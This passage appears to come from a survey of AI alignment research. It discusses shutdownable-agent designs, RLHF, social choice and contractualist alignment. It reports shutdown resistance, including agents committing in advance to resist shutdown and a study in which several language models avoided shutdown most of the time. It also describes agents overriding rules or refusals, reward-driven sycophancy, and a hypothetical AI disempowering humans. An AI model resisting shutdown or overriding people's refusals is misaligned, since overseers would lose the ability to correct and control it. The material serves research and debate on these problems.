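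| | Carries on, lucky | Carries on, unlucky | Shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Commitment | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Shutdown is still 50% likely (10% + 0.9 × 44.4%), and every unlucky run has become a lucky one. Gillen argued that both Thornley's and Petersen's rules would therefore select the commitment. He left people out to keep the example simple, but said it works the same way if a person controls the button and the agent can press or disconnect it. In that version, the agent would make its shutdown less likely after good luck, which Thornley wanted to prevent.

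Zhi-Xuan promised to think about the example, and noted that Thornley had already discussed similar cases and acknowledged them as a limitation. The example is a problem for the design, but it supports a weaker claim than Gillen's original one, because the agent still has no preference between shutting down and carrying on and has only changed the circumstances in which it shuts down.

Gillen had said that Thornley's rule sometimes lets an agent go through with the losing trades, and that the paper was therefore wrong to present Petersen's work as a formal version of the same argument. He later withdrew this point because he had misread one of Thornley's comments. He called the paper good overall and thought every argument he had looked at outside its section on expected utility was strong. Within that section, he agreed that separate, carefully bounded tools could work, but he expected locally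 complete preferences to break down in any agent capable of even weak forms of commitment or self-modification.

### Agents that ignore the chance of shutdown

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) further develops his proposal to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, meaning those in which shutdown comes at the same time. He credits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues with pointing out that similar conditions could be useful for contexts in general.

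One objection is that an agent with no preference between a short and a long history will choose between them at random, and so will sometimes resist shutdown. Thornley replies that outside of training, no action makes any shutdown time certain or impossible, so the agent always chooses between gambles that cover the same shutdown times with different probabilities. He proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will compare the gambles at each shutdown time separately and ignore how likely each time is.

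Take an agent that only wants to make paperclips:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90%) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent allows it, because doing so gets the agent one more paperclip no matter when shutdown happens. If designers could train the same indifference to contexts, the assistant in the tax example would do the taxes, because the session of persuasion would lose it 4 points whatever the user asks for next.

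Thornley admits that cases like Gillen's remain. In one of his, an agent that earns money can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown for it after good news. If shutdown comes early, the agent expects to earn $2 with or without the robot. If shutdown comes late, it expects $3.33 with the robot and $2.50 without. It therefore builds the robot if the robot is free, but not if it costs $1. The break-even cost is about 42 cents if early and late shutdown are weighted equally. Any cost at all keeps the agent from resisting after the news arrives, but only a large enough cost keeps it from committing beforehand. Thornley also expects agents to commit in the cheapest way available, which people could usually notice easily. This may be too optimistic about agents that can write and launch other programs at almost no cost.

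Thornley's agents have complete preferences over the options they face in deployment, which partly supports Gillen's suspicion that the incompleteness would disappear in use. They still don't maximize expected utility, because they violate independence instead. Money-pump arguments also exist for independence, so Thornley has to argue that changing their own preferences would be difficult for these agents and have significant drawbacks.

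Ignoring the chance of shutdown also makes Thornley's agents reckless. Suppose an agent can earn $1 honestly and have a 99% chance of staying on to earn another $100, or steal $2 and have only a 1% chance of staying on to earn the $100. Honest work is worth $100 on average and stealing is worth $3, but Thornley's agent steals, because stealing leaves it $1 richer whether or not it is shut down before earning the $100. Thornley replies that people could shut the agent down and retrain it not to break the law.

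Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, tested the training method in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). Their agents collected coins in small grids, where some coins were easier to reach after pressing a button that delayed shutdown. The reward shrank when an agent kept choosing the same run length, and the agent couldn't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy was to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as it could. On new grids, the agents collected about 75% of the coin value available for the run length they chose, 11% to 18% more than conventionally trained agents. A language model trained to choose among five written plans did almost perfectly. But the experiments did not test whether the training prevents agents from resisting shutdown, because nobody tried to shut them down.

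In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent can score well on these measures while giving up many of the coins it could have collected. If pressing the button would let an agent collect a thousand times as many coins, the agent should press it every time, but one trained this way still presses it only half the time. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, and say that an agent trained to collect the most coins overall would prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown.

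Thorstad also doubts that this trade-off is necessary, because a machine whose goals include satisfying people's wishes already has a reason to stop when they ask, as in the off-switch game. Thornley, however, intends his proposal as a third line of defense, in case developers fail to give machines the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches by modeling shutdown as an assistance game in which the person sends the machine both their preferences and a command to stop or continue.

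Experiments on language models don't yet show which account of shutdown resistance is right. Thorstad describes a 2026 study by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through math problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Instructing them to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests agents by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work. One reason agents give for not complying is that they are putting the task first, which either a utility maximizer or a tool with unclear instructions might do.

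## Aligning AI with the standards of its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that, to some extent, RLHF already trains AI systems to meet the standards of a role, although researchers describe it as alignment with preferences.

### What labelers judge

Someone who calls a knife good usually means that it cuts well, not that the world is better for having it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a goodness-of-a-kind judgment, because it rates something by a particular standard. Developers mostly ask labelers for judgments like this, such as which of two answers follows the instructions better. The labelers usually aren't reporting what they would want as users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that training on these comparisons targets a standard such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness, and that the comparisons are only data from which a model can learn that standard.

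If "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" is right about RLHF, the practice is less preferentist than researchers' descriptions of it, which undercuts part of the paper's claim that the dominant practice of alignment is preferentist. The paper does say that the usual description is misconceived. But developers still reduce the judgments they collect to a single score and pool the judgments of people who disagree, and the critique applies to both.

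Labelers also don't always judge by the standard they were given. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, cite evidence that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, and that labelers who lack expertise judge by fluency, confidence and length. A model trained on their judgments may learn to sound correct even when it is wrong. Developers who want truthful models therefore need a measure of truthfulness other than labelers' approval. Kazeev and Phan suggest forecasting scores and tests of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

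### The good assistant

Standards for single tasks don't tell a general-purpose assistant how to help someone over many years. For this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues turn to the ideal of a good assistant, which they describe by four marks:

- It doesn't presume to know for certain what a person prefers or values, and it is careful about applying what it learned in one context to another.
- It recognizes that some choices are hard. If someone is deciding whether to emigrate, it helps them understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is best.
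- It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values change without manipulating them.
- It respects other people. It might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and it might refuse to help.

The first mark is close to Russell's principle that machines should be uncertain about human preferences. The assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, but those preferences no longer settle how it should act. The third mark is the hardest to apply, because the assistant has to distinguish acceptable changes in values from manipulation, and the ideal doesn't include a test for this.

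AI companies already write standards for their assistants, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticizes and revises its own answers in light of written principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a step toward their proposal because it explicitly aims at a set of principles. The companies' documents fit less well with the proposal's other half, that the people affected should decide the standards, because the companies decide what goes into them. One experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, drew its principles from the public.

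Zhi-Xuan and Franklin have since become more critical of such documents. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that plain text doesn't separate values from slogans, and that developers have to keep patching vague principles that fail in new situations. For example, an AI moderator with a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who are reclaiming one. Edelman and colleagues propose representing values in a more structured way that includes the reasons for them, but acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

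### Pooling people's judgments

RLHF settles disagreements among labelers by a voting rule, whether or not the developers chose one. Suppose five labelers compare three answers. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Under the Borda count, an answer gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. B wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C, although most labelers put A first.

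*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count if it has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score. With the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted average win rate against its rivals equals its actual average win rate. If labelers compare each pair equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so B's score must be about 0.3 higher than A's. The reward model then predicts that 58% of labelers prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A to B.

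B is a reasonable compromise, since two labelers put A last and nobody puts B last, though a rule that rewards broad acceptability can also favor bland answers. A bigger worry is that the result depends on which other answers are compared. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two. Adding C makes B the winner, even though all five labelers consider C worse than B. In RLHF, a language model generates the answers, and it may produce many near-copies of one answer and few of another, which can also change the scores.

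Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. This changes the winner to A, even though taking a majority vote looks like a way of cleaning the data.

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, offers ways to fix this. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper by Vincent Conitzer, Stuart Russell and others, recommends using it to handle disagreement among labelers. The paper predates the critique of preferentism by a few months, so it is not a reply. Halpern and colleagues describe later work with a similar approach, including methods that train on people's comparisons without first reducing them to one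 score per answer.

A better voting rule doesn't help if developers ask the wrong question. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. With only two options, the Borda count, the Copeland rule and a simple majority vote all give the same result, but none of them settles whether the model should be allowed to generate the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if most labelers don't notice antisemitic tropes, counting all labels equally will train the model to miss them, so developers might choose labelers from the groups most at risk, or even defer to whoever objects most strongly.

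Social choice theorists can accept these suggestions, since they also study whom to ask and what to ask them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list social choice among the fields they want to draw on. A preferentist could also accept the veto. One justification offered for it is that everyone would prefer it once they understood the benefits and drawbacks, which is an appeal to informed preferences.

### Agreeing on standards

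Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not want a single powerful AI system to maximize the sum of everyone's utilities, even with ideal information about people's preferences. They doubt that people's utilities can be compared on one scale, as the weights in Harsanyi's theorem require. They also argue that planning for all of humanity would be too hard to compute, that no developer able to build such a system has an incentive to make it impartial, and that the system would concentrate enormous power. One could accept these last three objections, which concern a central planner, and still judge the overall result by how well it satisfies people's preferences, while leaving the decisions to many people and AI systems.

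The alternative is contractualist alignment, which aligns AI systems with standards that the affected parties have agreed to, or would agree to under fair conditions. The standards differ from one role to another. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, for example, and assistants should avoid harmful language. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this approach is less demanding for everyone. Developers can be largely self-interested as long as they gain from cooperating, machines have to learn a limited set of norms instead of everyone's preferences, and the public can debate high-level requirements without understanding every detail of training.

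"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" leaves open what makes an agreement fair. On one account, everyone only has to gain relative to a fair starting point. On another, which the paper favors, the standards must also be justifiable to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject.

The parties may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that if a system hardly affects anyone else, people can each use their own system and lose only what they would have gained by cooperating. They concede that disagreement is dangerous when a system does affect others, but they hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards to avoid the worst outcomes. They also expect norms to be much easier to agree on than a ranking of all possible consequences. This seems more plausible for the rules of the road than for what an assistant should say about abortion.

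### Simulating agreement

Most decisions are too small or too urgent for a negotiation. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach, and put in more effort when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. Applying an existing rule takes the least effort, simulating a negotiation between the people affected takes more, and holding a real one takes the most. For example, a town might ban noise after 10 p.m., but if every neighbor has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, an AI system that understands the rule's purpose would allow an exception.

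In the formal version, the best agreement is the one with the highest product of everyone's gains over not cooperating. If one arrangement gives two people gains of 4 each and another gives them 9 and 1, the first is better because its product is 16 rather than 9, even though its sum is smaller. Using the product also avoids comparing utilities between people, because halving the unit for one person's gains doubles every product and leaves the ranking the same. The machine chooses the method with the highest expected product minus the method's cost, and the units do matter for that choice.

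Levine and colleagues tested the idea by prompting four language models to decide 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent needs a protected file on a shared drive and can't reach the collaborator who owns it. Half the cases were easy, in that breaking the rule would bring a small benefit to the rule breaker alone, and half were hard, in that it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models told to follow rules wrote little and did almost perfectly on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation did almost perfectly on both but wrote the most. Those told to pick a method first were in between, and usually simulated a negotiation only in hard cases.

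The models in the experiment could match their method to the case, but the research team wrote the cases and defined the correct answers as those a simulated negotiation should reach, so the results don't show that the people affected would accept the decisions. In practice, the agent might be wrong about the file's owner, and the method would then give it a reason to override someone's actual refusal.

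A preferentist could object that this still relies on preferences, only at a higher level, since Levine and colleagues define mutual benefit in terms of the parties' preferences or welfare. Halpern and colleagues similarly point out that the constitution in Constitutional AI is itself a product of aggregating preferences about principles. The formula also requires a number for each person's gain, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people often can't supply when their values are incommensurable.

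Levine and colleagues say that much of their approach would also work with a different goal, such as finding a solution that nobody can reasonably reject. That goal would answer the objection, because a person can prefer a rule and still have no reasonable case against an alternative. But someone would then have to decide which objections are reasonable, and the parties can't settle that by agreement alone if they disagree about it.

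### Bad norms

In a direct reply to the 2024 paper, Kazeev and Phan share its rejection of preferentism but worry that parties with bad values will negotiate bad standards. In a country where bribery is normal, for example, an assistant that follows local norms might help its users pay bribes. They would instead train AI systems to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow variation only within those limits.

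Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that a standard permitting corruption fails their test of fairness, because the people harmed would reasonably reject it. The test protects those people only if they have a real say in the agreement, or if whoever simulates it represents them properly. Fixed limits avoid that problem, but someone still has to choose them, and lawfulness gives little protection where the law is unjust.

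The same difficulty came up in 2022, in comments on an earlier version of Zhi-Xuan's proposal. Zhi-Xuan wrote that AI systems should mostly propose changes and point out conflicts between existing rules, and should generally get the approval of the relevant human body before acting on new rules. This keeps people in charge of changing the norms, but a commenter objected that it leaves open how people should decide on them. With majority rule, 60% of the public could choose norms that exploit the other 40%, and with a requirement of unanimity, people may never agree on any norms.

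Good standards can also become outdated. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants keep a record of their values and pull them back toward that record. If people's values drift steadily and the assistant closes 10% of the gap between its record and their current values at each step, the record stays ten steps behind. In their simulations, strong alignment that doesn't adapt can keep people from adjusting to new conditions. The model assumes that assistants have this influence, so it can't establish how likely this outcome is.

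### Is contractualist AI safe?

William D'Alessandro, a philosopher at Oxford, warned in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024), shortly before the critique appeared, that AI systems guided by duties and consent could be dangerous. He considers several kinds of deontology, the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act doesn't depend mainly on its consequences. Many contractualist theories forbid imposing serious harm on people without their consent. Every life contains some serious harm, and nobody can consent to being born, so some philosophers have concluded that having children is wrong. An AI system that accepted this argument might try to persuade people to stop having children. If it aimed above all else to minimize its own future violations of the ban on such harm, and expected people to use it to create many new lives, it might even disempower or kill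 them to prevent this.

It seems people would reasonably reject any principle that leads to human extinction. D'Alessandro answers that a system certain of its principles might dismiss people's objections as irrational.

Adding a strict ban on causing harm doesn't easily fix this. Almost any action has some chance of causing serious harm, so a system forbidden to take any such risk could do almost nothing. A rule that forbids only actions above a certain level of risk doesn't rank the forbidden ones, and a system needs a ranking if it is forced to choose between a thousand deaths and human extinction.

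The scenario is a weaker objection to role standards than to giving a machine a complete moral theory. An assistant's role doesn't include deciding whether humanity should continue, and a system certain of its principles already lacks the first mark of a good assistant. D'Alessandro allows that moral alignment may be useful for more limited systems, such as chatbots. His argument is stronger against a powerful system that works out for itself what people would agree to. Even narrow roles face the difficulty about risk, because a standard such as "avoid harming others" has to include some way of weighing small chances of harm.

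### Whose standards?

Even people who agree on a role may judge it differently depending on whether they think about the machine or its designers. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train carrying four miners, who will die unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant judged one of four versions:

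| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | The train should be diverted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Judgments of the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly, which fits the idea that a standard belongs to a job rather than to whoever does it. But mentioning the engineers lowered support for diverting the train by 10 percentage points when participants judged the robot (p = 0.008), and by 13 when they judged the engineers (p = 0.001). There is weaker evidence that these judgments differed from those of the repairman. Participants were less likely to call it permissible for the programmed robot to divert the train than for the repairman to do so (p = 0.027), but neither version that mentioned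 the engineers differed significantly from the repairman version on whether the train should be diverted.

Every robot has designers, so the second and third groups were judging much the same machine. Developers who asked the public to set a standard for it could get different levels of support depending on whether they mentioned its designers. The majority view would stay the same in this case, but it might change on a more evenly divided question. The study covers one artificial dilemma in one country, and it doesn't specify whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data.

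Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a policy for all future cases, or they may object to leaving such decisions to machines at all. If the first is right, people negotiating a standard for AI systems may be stricter than people judging a single action, because they too are choosing a policy.
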